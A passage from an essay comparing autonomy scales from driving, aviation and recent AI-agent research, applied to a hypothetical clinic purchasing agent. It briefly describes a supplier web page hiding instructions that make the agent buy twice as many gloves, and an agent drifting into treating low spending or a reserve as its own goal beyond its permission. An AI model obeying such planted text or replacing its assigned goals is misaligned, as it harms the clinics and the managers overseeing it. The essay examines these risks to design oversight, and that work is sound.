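Purchasing allows more time than driving. If a clinic will run out of gloves on Friday, the agent can ask for help on Wednesday. But the manager also needs more time than a driver to understand the situation. A driver who looks up from a book can see much of what matters through the windscreen, whereas the manager may have to read through dozens of steps to find out what the agent has ordered and from whom.

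Drivers can also notice some failures without an alert. Under J3016, the person in a Level 3 car is expected to react to a burst tyre even if the system issues no request, because they will feel the car pull to one side. The manager gets no such signal when the agent misreads a stock count, and the resulting orders may look normal. If the agent relies on the manager as its fallback, it therefore has to detect its own faults better than a car does, or someone has to check its work at set times.

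Online shopping already has something like a request to intervene. The Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) is a specification for software that handles purchases between buyers and sellers. Its *Checkout Capability* requires a person to finalise each purchase by hand unless both sides use an extension that removes this step. The seller can also escalate a checkout, for example when a large order requires the buyer's review, and hand it to the buyer through a link. But according to UCP's *Schema Reference*, an unfinished checkout expires after six hours by default. If the agent opened a checkout at eight in the evening and the seller escalated it to the manager, it would expire at two in the morning.

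The clinic chain therefore has to decide what happens when nobody answers. It could stop the agent from ordering at night, or give it a fallback that needs no person, as at Level 4. Formally putting the manager on call would not solve the problem, because the order would still be left unfinished if the manager didn't answer a message at two in the morning.

### When a half-placed order is safely stopped

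A car stopped on the hard shoulder is usually safe enough, but an agent that stops halfway through a job may leave problems behind. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) contrasts chatbots, whose wrong answers a user can ignore, with agents, whose actions have effects that outlast the conversation and are often hard to reverse. Each step an agent takes may also rest on an unchecked assumption from an earlier one.

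Whether halting the agent is a safe stop depends on how far the order has got. If the agent halts while it is still filling in a UCP checkout, the checkout eventually expires and the chain loses no money, but the clinic still has no gloves. Once the seller has accepted the request to complete the purchase, halting the agent no longer stops the order. The agent can't change the order by then, and an attempt to cancel may arrive too late. UCP therefore forbids the buyer's software from treating an order as cancelled until the seller reports that it is.

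If the agent wrongly assumes that the order failed and places it again, the chain could end up with two deliveries and two bills. To stop safely, the agent has to keep checking until the seller reports that the order is complete or cancelled, and then record the result for whoever takes over, much as a Level 4 car finishes a tight bend before handing over control. The agent can't do this if the manager cuts off all of its access during a purchase. The closest case in J3016 is a breakdown that disables the driving system itself, after which the vehicle may stop wherever it is in its lane. The standard calls this a "failure mitigation strategy" and doesn't count it as part of the system's fallback.

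Orders may also depend on each other. Suppose the agent buys syringes from one supplier and the only needles that fit them from another. If it stops between the two purchases, each order is in a stable state, but the clinics have syringes they can't use. The safe stopping points are before the first purchase and after the second, so the agent needs to confirm that both items are available before it buys either.

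Even a clean stop can cause harm if it lasts, because clinics keep using supplies. J3016 mentions a "limp-home mode", in which a car with a fault continues at reduced speed or with limited steering until it can stop. The clinic chain could do something similar by switching to the simple stock program that reorders gloves whenever a clinic runs low. People would have to decide in advance which other supplies the program should cover and which ones the clinics can do without.

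## Aviation scales, from autopilot modes to assigned goals

SAE International's driving automation scale does not cover the choice of route, but airliners have stored their routes in computers since the 1980s. Pilots use one set of controls to turn or descend and another to change the route, so aviation has decades of experience with the difference between a short command and a lasting plan. Aviation researchers have also written scales that, unlike Sheridan's ten levels, grade what people hand over to a machine.

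### The autopilot panel and the programmed route

An airliner's autopilot can take instructions from two places. One is a panel below the windscreen, where a pilot sets a heading, altitude or speed. If the pilot selects due east, the aircraft turns east and holds that heading until it gets another command, whatever lies ahead.

The other is the flight management system (FMS), a computer that stores the route as a series of named points, many of them radio beacons. In a mode Boeing calls LNAV (lateral navigation), the autopilot flies from each point to the next and makes the turns itself. Pilots enter most of the route before departure and can edit it in the air. If they press the heading-select button, the aircraft leaves the programmed route and follows the heading set on the panel.

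Pilots and researchers often call the panel commands tactical and the programmed route strategic. A heading usually lasts a few minutes, for example while a controller keeps two aircraft apart, whereas the route covers the whole flight. Airbus similarly distinguishes between "selected" guidance from the panel and "managed" guidance from the FMS.

"Strategic" here describes how far ahead an instruction extends, not who chose its purpose. The airline chose the destination before the pilots boarded, and the route is a means of getting there. An autopilot may follow a programmed route for nine hours or hold a heading for two minutes, but in neither case does it choose the destination.

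The purchasing agent could receive both kinds of instruction. "Order 400 gloves today" is like a heading, and a standing list of products, quantities and suppliers is like a programmed route. Changing the list takes no more typing than placing the order, but it affects every later order.

### Consent, exception and delegation

Charles Billings, who studied cockpit automation at NASA, wanted automation to serve purposes that people had already stated. In a 1991 definition quoted by the National Academies, he described human-centred automation as working cooperatively with people "in pursuit of stated objectives". In his later book, Billings treats automation as one of several resources a pilot can use to accomplish a mission, which he divides into functions, tasks and subtasks.

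Billings distinguished three ways for a pilot to manage automation:

- In management by delegation, the pilot gives the automation a limited job, such as climbing to a set altitude, and decides what comes next.
- In management by consent, the automation can handle much more of the flight, but it needs the pilot's agreement before it takes an important step.
- In management by exception, the automation goes ahead and keeps the pilot informed, and the pilot steps in only to object.

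Consent is close to level 5 on Sheridan's list, and exception is close to levels 6 and 7. Delegation is harder to place because it describes the size of the job as well as the pilot's chance to intervene.

Billings ranked delegation as the least automated of the three because the pilot delegates so little. A purchasing manager who tells the agent to buy 400 gloves from a named supplier is delegating in this sense, and the job is purely tactical. Strategic delegation goes well beyond what Billings meant by "delegation".

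Like Sheridan's levels, management by consent and management by exception do not specify what the decision is about. Both also depend on the pilot understanding what the automation is about to do.

### The wrong beacon near Cali

On 20 December 1995, American Airlines Flight 965 from Miami hit a mountain while descending towards Cali, Colombia. Of the 163 people on board, 159 died. Aeronautica Civil's *Cali Accident Report* (1996), the official Colombian investigation, records no malfunctions on the Boeing 757 before departure. Both pilots had thousands of hours of experience, although the first officer had never flown to Cali. The flight had left Miami almost two hours late.

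About seven minutes before the crash, the approach controller cleared the flight to the Cali beacon and asked the crew to report when they passed Tulua, a beacon on the way. The captain entered a direct course to Cali in the flight management system, which then removed the points in between from the display. Aviation Safety Network lists four contributing factors identified by the investigators, and the removal of these points is one of them.

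The controller then offered a different runway, which the crew could approach straight from the north. The captain accepted, though the aircraft was still high and needed to descend quickly. The new approach led past a beacon called Rozo, and at 21:37:29 the captain asked to fly directly to it.

The approach chart identified Rozo by the letter R, but in the FMS database R meant Romeo, a beacon more than 100 miles away on the same radio frequency. One pilot selected R, and the aircraft turned left towards Romeo. According to US Deadly Events' *1995 — Dec 20, American Air 965 crash, incorrect approach vector, Buga, Colombia*, the crew pressed heading select 87 seconds after the turn began. This disengaged LNAV, and the aircraft began turning right. It was now over mountains and still descending.

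The recordings in Aeronautica Civil's report show how confused the crew had become. At 21:40:01 the captain asked whether the controller still wanted them to go to Tulua, which was already behind them. He then had trouble finding Tulua and offered to enter it in the FMS. The first officer didn't want it, and the captain suggested flying directly to Rozo. At 21:41:15 a terrain warning sounded. The crew applied full power and raised the nose, but the speed brakes, panels on the wings that help an aircraft descend, were still extended, and the recording ended 13 seconds after the warning.

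Entering a single letter had sent the aircraft towards a different part of Colombia. The entry was strategic in the cockpit sense, because the autopilot would have continued to Romeo if nobody had intervened. But it did not change the purpose of the flight, since both pilots still wanted to land at Cali. They had made a mistake about how to get there, and the FMS carried out an instruction that neither of them intended.

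The accident is therefore good evidence that a brief input can have a lasting effect, but weaker evidence that danger comes only from the programmed route. A pilot could have started the same left turn with the heading knob. A command from the panel also turned the aircraft back to the right, across the mountains, while it was still descending. By then, undoing the wrong entry was not enough to make the flight safe, because the aircraft was no longer in the same place.

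The purchasing manager could make a similar mistake with a product code. Suppose "GL" means gloves in the clinic chain's own records but glucose in a supplier's catalogue. In a one-off order, the mix-up causes one unwanted delivery, but in the standing list it sends glucose to twelve clinics every week while their gloves run out. Correcting the code prevents further wrong orders, but the clinics still need the missing gloves.

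One precaution is to require approval for any change to the standing list, even if the next order is cheap, and to show the approver the product's full name. But a similar requirement didn't prevent the crash of Flight 965. American Airlines' procedures required a pilot to verify a route change and get the other pilot's agreement before executing it, but the crew skipped that step while hurrying to land.

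Another safeguard works even if no one notices the wrong entry. According to the FAA's *Boeing 757-223*, the accident prompted the requirement for terrain awareness and warning systems in transport aircraft. These compare the aircraft's position and path with a map of the ground ahead, so they can warn the crew earlier than the system on Flight 965 did. The warning doesn't depend on which beacon the pilots meant to choose. Similarly, software could warn the manager whenever a clinic was on course to run out of gloves, whatever the reason. But such a warning protects against only one kind of harm.

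### From assigned plans to assigned goals

Drones have no crew on board, so their designers must specify more fully what the aircraft should do without a pilot. In 2002, Bruce Clough of the US Air Force Research Laboratory proposed a scale of drone autonomy in the paper *Metrics, Schmetrics!* He distinguished an automatic system, which does exactly what it is programmed to do, from an autonomous one, which makes choices.

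The scale runs from 0 to 10. For each level, Clough described how the aircraft observes its surroundings, makes sense of them, decides and acts. The descriptions also include what people assign to the aircraft, which changes as the level rises. The last column of the table applies the same progression to the purchasing agent.

| Level | What people assign to the aircraft | A comparable instruction to the purchasing agent |
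|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing, since a pilot flies it remotely | None, since the manager fills in each order |
| 1 | A mission planned in advance | "Place these 40 orders on these dates" |
| 2–3 | A mission that people can change in flight, or that the aircraft can abandon after a fault | "Place these orders, but stop if something goes wrong" |
| 4–5 | A tactical plan, for one aircraft and then for a group | "Follow this plan and work around any delays" |
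| 6–7 | Tactical goals for a group | "Keep these clinics in gloves this week" |
| 8–9 | Strategic goals for a group | "Keep the clinics supplied on €40,000 a month" |
| 10 | Very little guidance | Hardly any instruction |

Two changes on this scale matter most for oversight. People switch from assigning a plan to assigning a goal between levels 5 and 6, and the goals change from tactical to strategic between levels 7 and 8. Sheridan's list has no equivalent of either change.

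A manager can check work against a plan step by step. If the plan was to buy 400 gloves on Tuesday and the agent bought 300 on Thursday, the difference is obvious. If the agent was given only a goal, the manager has to judge whether its choices were reasonable ways to reach that goal, and the results may come too late to help. It therefore makes sense to start asking agents to explain their choices when they move from plans to goals, even if every order is small.

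But Clough's scale doesn't quite locate the point where an agent starts to choose ends. Its example of a strategic goal at level 8 is to hunt for Scud missiles. People have already chosen the missiles as the target, and the aircraft work out where to look and how to divide the search, much as soldiers do when a commander gives them an aim and leaves them the method. Even at level 9, where individual aircraft set their own tactical goals, people set the strategic goal. A common definition of autonomy for drones likewise has the system achieve a goal that human operators assigned.

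"Strategic" also has its military meaning here, so it refers to an aim's scale as well as its place above other aims. An instruction to make dressings less painful would be small in scale, although it would give the purchasing agent a new goal.

The levels also combine several abilities. At higher levels, people assign broader goals, and the aircraft must cooperate with more partners, sense more of the battlefield and predict what an enemy will do. These abilities may well develop together in a squadron of drones. But anyone can type the kind of broad goal found at level 8 into a software agent that works alone and knows little about the clinics, and doing so doesn't give the agent the other abilities that Clough expected at that level.

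### Three axes instead of one

By the early 2000s, several US agencies had their own ways of grading unmanned vehicles. According to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an ad hoc government working group formed to find common definitions and ways of measuring autonomy. Huang, Messina and Albus (2007) presented the group's models in *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework*.

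ALFUS has three axes: how little help the system needs from people (human independence), how difficult its job is (mission complexity), and how difficult its surroundings are (environmental complexity). RoboticLab's *Autonomy levels* explains that ALFUS is a model for combining different test measurements into a level of autonomy, not a test itself.

Suppose two purchasing agents each work for a week without asking for help. One reorders a single kind of glove from a reliable supplier at a fixed price. The other supplies twelve clinics with hundreds of products during a shortage, while prices change daily. They score the same on human independence, but the second has a harder mission and environment. A scale that measures only how often people intervene, such as Kugele and colleagues' proposed share of time without user input, would not distinguish them.

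Clough's scale combines parts of all three axes in one ranking. Rating each axis separately makes it easier to see why one system ranks above another, and a manager could respond to each axis differently. For example, if a supplier goes bankrupt and the environment becomes more difficult, the manager can check on the agent more often without changing its job.

Combining the separate axes into a single number requires weighting them, and a purchasing manager may care far more about unreliable suppliers than about the number of products. In *Coming to Terms*, Newman (2020) called aviation's "levels of autonomy" unsound, citing ALFUS as one of the existing scales, and observed that the field had no clear and agreed definition of autonomy.

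None of ALFUS's three axes shows who chose the purpose. A job with 200 steps can be complex even if someone else specified every step. Choosing between cheap dressings and less painful ones is simple and takes one click in a calm environment, yet it may determine the agent's goal. Mission complexity would rank these two jobs in the opposite order from a measure of strategic authority. ALFUS is more useful for judging whether an agent can handle a job than for deciding who should set its aims.

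### How EASA divides authority

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) classifies AI by how much authority people give up to it. In the 2024 version of its concept paper on machine learning, authority means the extent to which the AI system or its end user, such as a pilot or an air traffic controller, can make decisions without asking the other. EASA started from the four functions in Parasuraman and colleagues' model and added distinctions about how far the user can check and override the system.

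| Level | What the AI system does | The user's authority | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | Helps the user gather or analyse information | Full | Organising incoming information |
| 1B | Helps the user choose an action | Full | Suggesting a radio frequency |
| 2A | Decides or acts under the user's direction | Full | An automatic landing that the pilot can break off |
| 2B | Makes some decisions itself and shares tasks with the user | Partial | A virtual co-pilot |
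| 3A | Decides and acts, with a user who can override it when an alert makes this necessary | Limited | A fleet of drones with one supervisor |
| 3B | Decides and acts with no user involved | None | A flight that nobody supervises |

At Level 2A the machine may do most of the work, but the user keeps full authority because they can check every decision and intervene in every action. At 2B the user can still intervene in every action, but the system makes some decisions with relative independence. The change is larger at 3A, where the user can override only selected decisions and actions, and only when alerted.

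EASA (2026) also listed a Level 0 in a paper for a September conference of aviation authorities. This level covers AI that gathers and analyses information without direct contact with a user or any link to a decision. Cockpit products so far tend to keep the pilot in charge. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) describes a system from the Spanish company Kairós that helps crews compare options and identify uncertainty. The company says the pilot remains the decision-maker, which fits Level 1B.

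EASA's rules explain how to assign a level to a job made up of many steps, which Sheridan's list does not. An applicant must classify the high-level tasks that people and the system share, without splitting them into small functions. If several levels apply, the highest counts, and when in doubt the applicant assumes the higher level. The purchasing agent's rating would therefore depend on how it restocks clinics, not on steps such as reloading a frozen web page.

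The resulting level is static. An agent that asks for approval on weekdays but places orders without it at weekends would get its weekend level all week. That level would describe its weekday behaviour poorly, but EASA uses it to decide what evidence a developer must provide, so it has to cover everything the system can do.

EASA considers the danger of a failure separately from the system's level of authority, calling safety impact "an additional criterion" in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*. A system that only advises can still need strict testing if a pilot might act on bad advice, and one that acts alone may need less if its failure would do little harm.

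The goal also stays the same across the levels, while authority over tasks shifts. EASA defines a goal as a "predefined higher-level purpose". In its example for Level 2B, the goal is to manage the flight profile, and one of the high-level tasks is to descend. The AI system handles speed while the pilot handles the aircraft's attitude and trim. The two can reassign tasks and adjust their strategies during the flight, but only within a fixed set of tasks and towards the shared goal. This division of tasks doesn't cover an agent that decides low spending matters more than full shelves.

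EASA is still turning this guidance into rules. Its first proposal, from November 2025, covers systems that assist people or work cooperatively with them, and a second will apply the general requirements to individual parts of aviation. When Ryan reported in September 2026, EASA had not yet responded to the comments on the first proposal. In June, EASA (2026) published a proposed new version of the concept paper, which extends the guidance to Level 3, where the user may be remote or absent.

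mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an unofficial summary of that version, describes two forms of oversight for Level 3. In remote oversight, a person intervenes when the system raises an alert. In delegated oversight, a separate technical system does the monitoring. Both require someone to decide in advance what counts as a problem. If the purchasing agent began to favour low spending, an alert for empty shelves would go off only once the shelves were empty, and an alert for overspending would never go off.

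## Autonomy levels written for AI agents

Engineers wrote the driving and aviation scales for machines that do one kind of job. The same AI agent may compare glove prices and draft a contract, so researchers and companies have begun writing scales for agents in general. Many of these scales keep the numbered levels used for driving, but they differ in what the levels rank.

### Five roles for the user

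Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, rank AI agents by the role each leaves to its user. They define autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without the user's involvement. The user is whoever makes the initial request, and may be another AI agent. The last column of the table applies their five roles to the purchasing agent.

| Level | User's role | How they divide the work | Control the user must have | The purchasing agent |
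|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans, and the agent helps on request | Approval or a request before any action | The manager plans the month's purchases and asks the agent for prices |
| 2 | Collaborator | Both plan and work, and the user can edit or take over anything | Handover in both directions and a shared view of progress | The manager buys disinfectant while the agent buys gloves |
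| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and does most of the work, but asks for expertise and preferences | A way to give detailed feedback | The agent asks what matters in a dressing, then buys one |
| 4 | Approver | The agent asks only when it is stuck or about to do something consequential | Approval, under conditions the user can set | The agent picks the dressings and asks for a signature above €2,000 |
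| 5 | Observer | The agent does everything and takes no input | An emergency off switch | The manager can read the log or shut the agent down |

To show that the level is a design choice, Feng and colleagues imagine running one agent at different levels with the same model, tools and request, which is to help a user understand how generative AI has affected the US economy. At level 1, the agent suggests search terms while the user does the research. At level 3, it drafts a plan, revises it if the user objects, and asks which topics to explore further. At level 4, it shows the plan without waiting for comments and interrupts the user only for things like a password or the report's format. At level 5, it delivers a finished report. A very capable agent can therefore run at level 1, and a weak one can run at a high level if its task is simple enough.

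Feng and colleagues also separate autonomy from agency, which in their usage depends partly on an agent's tools. An agent that does sums all day with only a calculator and no supervision has high autonomy and low agency, while an agent with many tools that keeps asking for feedback has more agency and less autonomy.

The step from level 3 to level 4 is closest to the line between tactical and strategic decisions. A level 3 agent asks what the user wants from a dressing, which gives someone at the clinic chain a chance to mention pain. A level 4 agent decides that itself and asks only for approval, so the manager may approve the cheap dressings on price alone.

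But the scale doesn't define where that line falls. At level 1 the user does the long-term planning. Feng and colleagues don't specify where long-term planning ends and short-term planning begins, or how an agent can tell that a decision depends on someone's preferences. If the manager of a level 1 agent says "order dressings for the Tuesday clinic", the agent could treat the choice of dressing as short-term planning and decide without asking.

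### Testing and certifying a level

Feng and colleagues propose finding an agent's level with an "assisted evaluation", which measures how much help the agent needs. The tester sets a threshold for success, say 90% of the tasks, and the agent first works alone. If it reaches the threshold, it is at level 5. Otherwise, the tester reruns the tasks and gives approvals, as at level 4, then adds advice, as at level 3, and so on. The agent's level is the one where it reaches the threshold with the least help. Placing an agent at level 1 takes five rounds, so testers can save money by starting at the level they expect.

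This test would add useful information because ordinary benchmarks record only whether an agent succeeds. However, the result depends on the agent's ability as well as its design. Suppose the purchasing agent never consults anyone and gets 70% of its orders right. It would fail the first round, so the test wouldn't place it at level 5, even though it runs without human involvement. A low rating could mean that the developers built the agent to consult people, or that it makes too many ordering mistakes.

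Feng and colleagues would use such tests to support "autonomy certificates". A government institute, a nonprofit or a company would certify the highest level at which an agent may operate with a particular model, set of tools and environment. The developer would submit the agent along with an "autonomy case", an evidence-based argument that the agent behaves at that level and no higher. The certifier would then run its own private tests. The developer would have to renew the certificate after adding a tool or moving the agent to a new environment.

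Certificates could help developers who combine agents from several companies. A team of only level 1 agents would wait for instructions, while level 5 agents might communicate so little that nobody could steer them. But certificates don't measure safety, and agents at different levels can pose similar risks. Feng and colleagues judge this to be true of a level 5 agent that can earn money alone and a level 4 agent that can do so after one simple approval.

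### Ranking by tasks and by code

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, stay closer to the driving levels. Their scale runs from A.0, where the system can act only as its principal (the person or group it acts for) dictates, to A.5, where it performs all tasks without oversight. At A.2 the agent handles a range of tasks while the principal stays ready to take control. At A.3 it handles most tasks but relies on the principal for "critical determinations", and at A.4 it handles all tasks in certain circumstances. They don't define a critical determination, so the clinic chain would have to decide whether replacing a disinfectant is one.

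Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate three other properties separately. Efficacy depends on how much an agent can change and on whether it acts in a simulation, through human intermediaries, or directly in the physical world. Generality is the range of tasks it can do. Goal complexity ranges from agents that directly pursue a single goal to agents that can generate their own goals and interpret underspecified ones.

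Separating goals from the autonomy scale is an improvement, because an agent can then be rated as having a lot of freedom in pursuing a simple aim. But the goal scale ranks interpreting a vague instruction highest, above balancing many difficult subgoals, even though an agent told to "keep us in gloves" has to interpret a vague instruction from the start.

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) ranks agents by how much of a program the AI model controls. At the lowest level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At the levels above that, the model gains control over which path the program takes, which tools it uses, and whether it continues. At the top level, the model writes and runs new code.

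Mitchell and colleagues argue against the top level of autonomy because people lose the ability to foresee what the system can do. At lower levels, developers decide which code an agent can use, so they can, for example, block it from contacting outsiders. An agent that writes its own code may create processes that no guardrail covers. Mitchell and colleagues also examine values such as accuracy, privacy and safety, and conclude that risks to people grow as users give up control. They cite a 1980 false alarm in which US computers showed more than 2,000 Soviet missiles approaching, and people found the error by checking other warning systems.

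The point about unforeseen code is strong, but the evidence for a general rise in risk comes from earlier research and product descriptions, not from measured harm. The conclusion also depends on how full autonomy is defined. In their argument, Mitchell and colleagues use the term for agents that write and run code "beyond predefined constraints", but their table mentions only creating and running new code. The table's definition would include a coding agent confined to a sealed test computer, even if a person approved every run.

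They find no clear benefit in full autonomy. Feng and colleagues suggest two possible exceptions: an agent in a closed environment that can't affect the outside world, and work so complex that user intervention would worsen the result. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel consider full autonomy undesirable unless the agent's effects are contained, its capabilities are limited and it is reliably aligned with what people want.

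### One agent, two opposite ratings

The scales can rank the same agent in opposite ways. The table shows the purchasing agent in two set-ups.

| Set-up | Feng and colleagues | Mitchell and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| The manager plans the purchases and approves each order. When asked for a forecast, the agent writes and runs a short program | Level 1, the lowest | Fully autonomous, the highest of five |
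| The agent has only ready-made tools. It orders without asking, and the manager can only watch or shut it down | Level 5, the highest | Multi-step agent, the fourth of five |

Both ratings are correct, because one scale measures the user's involvement and the other measures control over the program. The scales also differ on Replit Agent, a real product that builds software. Feng and colleagues put it at level 3 in June 2025, but it would reach the top level in Mitchell and colleagues' table because it writes and runs code.

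*Defining AI Agents*, a September 2026 survey by Lassiter and Bent, sets out four autonomy scales. The scales roughly agree on the extremes, with people in control at one end and an AI system acting without them at the other. In between, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rank autonomy by how many tasks the agent can do alone, Feng and colleagues by the user's role, and a 2023 scale by Morris and colleagues by the AI's role. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD)'s four levels depend on whether a person must approve an action, can stop it, or has no part in it.

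The scales even use the same word for different parties. The "consultant" is the AI at Morris and colleagues' second level but the user at Feng and colleagues' third. Researchers also disagree on whether any agent has reached the top level. Lassiter and Bent write that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation, but Feng and colleagues had already put two research systems at level 5: Voyager, which plays the video game Minecraft, and The AI Scientist, which automates research.

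### Capability, permission and reach

Feng and colleagues treat the autonomy level as a choice but give developers no procedure for making it. Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) offer a procedure, written for the oil company ExxonMobil, in *Separating Capability from Permission*. Reviewers first rate what a system can do, from C1 to C5. That rating caps what the company may allow it to do, from A1 to A5. The reviewers then choose a permitted level with acceptable risk, at or below that cap.

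Given the goal of finding and fixing gaps in drilling data, one of the company's systems can plan the steps, diagnose the cause and start a repair job, which makes it C4. It runs under supervision (A3) because a bad repair job could corrupt other data. Another system helps engineers who review about 20,000 field reports a year. It is C3 but only gives advice (A2), partly because nobody can undo a wrong choice of equipment size once the equipment is down a well.

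At A4, people set the goals and constraints but no longer supervise individual steps. At A5, they set only policies, and the system makes the decisions within them. A purchasing agent with permission for A4 exceeds that permission if it starts treating low spending as its aim, because people set the goals at A4. A scale that only describes behaviour would place the same agent at a higher level without showing that it had exceeded its permission.

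In *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, Safin and Balta (2026) combine Feng and colleagues' levels with a second scale for the reach of an agent's actions. At the lowest level, an agent can only reason about material it receives. Higher levels add safe local tools, then read-only access to outside sources, then changes that are easy to undo, such as drafts. The top level covers changes that are hard to undo, such as payments. Safin and Balta point out that reversibility is a property of the action and doesn't depend on who authorises it.

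Safin and Balta recommend less reach as autonomy rises, because people have fewer chances to correct mistakes. By this reasoning, the purchasing agent could watch prices all night without supervision. An agent that carried out a whole procurement, making binding entries at every step without sign-off, would be the hardest to justify. The clinic chain could reduce that agent's reach by having it write draft orders for someone to confirm. Safin and Balta describe the trade-off only qualitatively, though, and leave measuring it to later work.

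*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) rates an agent's risk by its autonomy and reach. It scores the agent from 1 to 3 on each of twelve dimensions. An agent is in the high-risk tier if it scores 3 on any dimension or is at level 5 on Feng and colleagues' scale. In the paper's examples, agents that carry out purchases and payments are at level 3 on that scale and are rated medium risk.

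That rating is hard to accept for the purchasing agent. Such agents score 1 for authority to act, which the rubric defines as "read-only or advisory", while full authority to execute transactions scores 3. Raising that score to 3 would increase the average only from 1.25 to 1.42, but it would move the agent into the high-risk tier.

### The case for keeping levels

Jim Reavis, who runs an industry body called the Cloud Security Alliance, makes a good case for levels in *Leveling Up Autonomy in Agentic AI* (Reavis, 2026). The levels of driving automation gave regulators, manufacturers, insurers and drivers a common language, and Reavis wants the same for agents. At the lowest level of the proposed scale, the AI only informs people. At the next level people approve each action, then a whole plan, then they let the agent act freely within set boundaries, and then they give it broad freedom but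 monitor it. At the highest level, the agent sets its own goals.

Such a scale gives an organisation a simple way to match its precautions to an agent's freedom. Reavis suggests that a business owner could authorise an agent at level 1, while level 3 might need a formal review board and level 4 executive approval. Software would also have to enforce the boundaries, since a written policy can't stop an agent that has access to the wrong system.

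Levels might also help decide who is responsible for harm. The UK's Automated Vehicles Act shifts liability from a car's occupant to manufacturers or software developers above certain levels of autonomy. The think tank interface uses the Act as a model and proposes a similar shift towards developers when an agent's autonomy leaves the user little control. Zheng and colleagues instead make the organisation that delegated the authority accountable at A5.

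I think Zheng and colleagues' rule is better when the user chooses the autonomy level. Unlike a passenger, the clinic chain can raise its agent's level by turning off approvals. If doing so also moved liability to the developer, the chain would have a reason to stop checking the agent's work.

A common language would also help users. Lassiter and Bent describe a study in which people hesitated to instruct agents because they couldn't tell how much the agents might do. But a label helps only if it means the same thing to everyone. A purchasing agent that orders freely up to €2,000 and asks first for anything above that is at level 3 on Reavis's scale and level 4 on the scale by Feng and colleagues.

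### Do the driving levels fit agents?

A driving level is informative partly because of what driving is like. Carrying the levels over to agents means assuming that four things are true of their work too:

1. The task has a fixed end.
2. Someone can state its working conditions in advance.
3. One machine faces one human.
4. A person can take over in time.

It is reasonable to assume a fixed goal for a car or for an agent that matches invoices to deliveries, but not for an agent with a broader mandate. Some scales drop the assumption at their upper levels. *A Survey of Data Agents* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) adapts J3016 to agents that manage and analyse data. Its level 3 agent designs its own way of doing a task under supervision, while its level 4 agent looks for problems worth solving and solves them unsupervised. Agents therefore choose their own tasks only at the level where supervision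 ends. Like Sheridan's list, the scale has no level for an agent that proposes its own tasks and waits for approval.

Only some of the conditions for an agent's work can be stated in advance. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) adapts the driving levels to company software but calls the transfer "not mechanical". It replaces a car's design domain with the conditions under which a policy is valid, and the safe stop with a return to an earlier stable state. Software can check many of these conditions, such as whether a supplier is approved and a price is normal. But agents also read text written by other people, and Liu and colleagues describe attacks that hide instructions in it. A faded lane marking may confuse a car but doesn't give it instructions, whereas an approved supplier's web page could instruct the purchasing agent to buy twice as many gloves at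 the normal price.

A model update can also change an agent's performance when its surroundings stay the same. *Soei* (2026), a proposal for coding agents, therefore grants a level for one class of tasks at a time, based on test results. The agent automatically loses the level if later results get worse, so a level is more like a licence that needs regular renewal than a manufacturer's description of a car.

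The assumption of one machine and one human fits agents least well. Feng and colleagues allow the user to be another AI agent, so the purchasing agent could be at level 4 while a second agent approves its orders and no person reviews any of them. A group of agents can also do more than any member can alone. In ExxonMobil's data-repair system, each agent is C3 alone, but together they are C4. Liu and colleagues give a group the highest risk tier of any member, but applying the same rule to capability would have rated that system C3. An organisation can avoid both problems by rating the whole system and counting only people as approvers.

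Taking over in time requires someone to notice that the agent needs help. *Agents of Chaos* examined agents that could send email, manage files and run commands on a computer. It put them at level 2 of Mirsky's six-level scale because they couldn't reliably recognise when a task was beyond them or when to defer to their owners. Level 3 requires an agent to notice its limits and hand over control. The study dates from February 2026, so newer agents may do better.

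A designer can remove the need for a quick takeover in some tasks. For example, a draft order can wait until the manager wakes up, as long as the clinic has enough gloves for the night. Rolling back to an earlier state is less dependable, because software can restore a database but can't recover gloves the clinic has already used.

The objections are weaker if a level applies to one kind of decision instead of a whole agent. Safin and Balta describe a public-sector system that routes incoming documents to the right department. It operates at level 5 when it is confident and routes a document by itself, and at level 4 when it refers a doubtful one to an expert. The clinic chain could likewise put glove orders at level 5 and the choice of a new disinfectant at level 3. Assigning levels this way would keep much of the common language Reavis wants. However, a single certificate for the whole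 agent would give a buyer less information than a certificate for each kind of decision, which would require many more tests.

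## What is handed over when a task is delegated

The clinic chain could let its purchasing agent order gloves freely while supervising disinfectant orders more closely, but it would first need to know what it was delegating in each case. Autonomy levels mostly describe how involved people stay, while theories of delegation describe what the agent receives, which can range from a list of steps to the authority to decide the work's purpose.

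| What people hand over | An instruction to the purchasing agent | What the agent decides |
|---|---|---|
| Execution only | "Order 400 of these gloves from this supplier today" | How to fill in the form |
| Choice of means | "Get 400 gloves to the north clinic by Friday" | Which supplier to use and what to pay |
| Choice of subgoals | "Keep the clinics supplied on €40,000 a month" | Whether to build up a reserve before winter |
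| Choice of ends | "Run purchasing however you think best" | Whether patients' comfort matters more than cost |

An agent that chooses only means and subgoals is doing tactical work, however long the work lasts. Subgoals need the most care because an agent can start treating them as ends. Building a reserve of gloves helps keep the clinics supplied, so it is tactical as long as the agent would use up the reserve when a clinic needed it. If the agent protected the reserve while a clinic ran short, it would be treating the reserve as an end.

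### Closed and open delegation

Researchers had a theory of these differences long before language-model agents existed. Cristiano Castelfranchi and Rino Falcone argued in *Towards a theory of delegation for agent-based systems* (1998) that an account of autonomy should start from the kinds and levels of delegation. A year later, they described those levels in *Levels of Delegation and Levels of Help for Agents with Adjustable Autonomy*. They call the party who hands over a task the client and the party who takes it on the contractor. They define a task as an action paired with the result it should produce.

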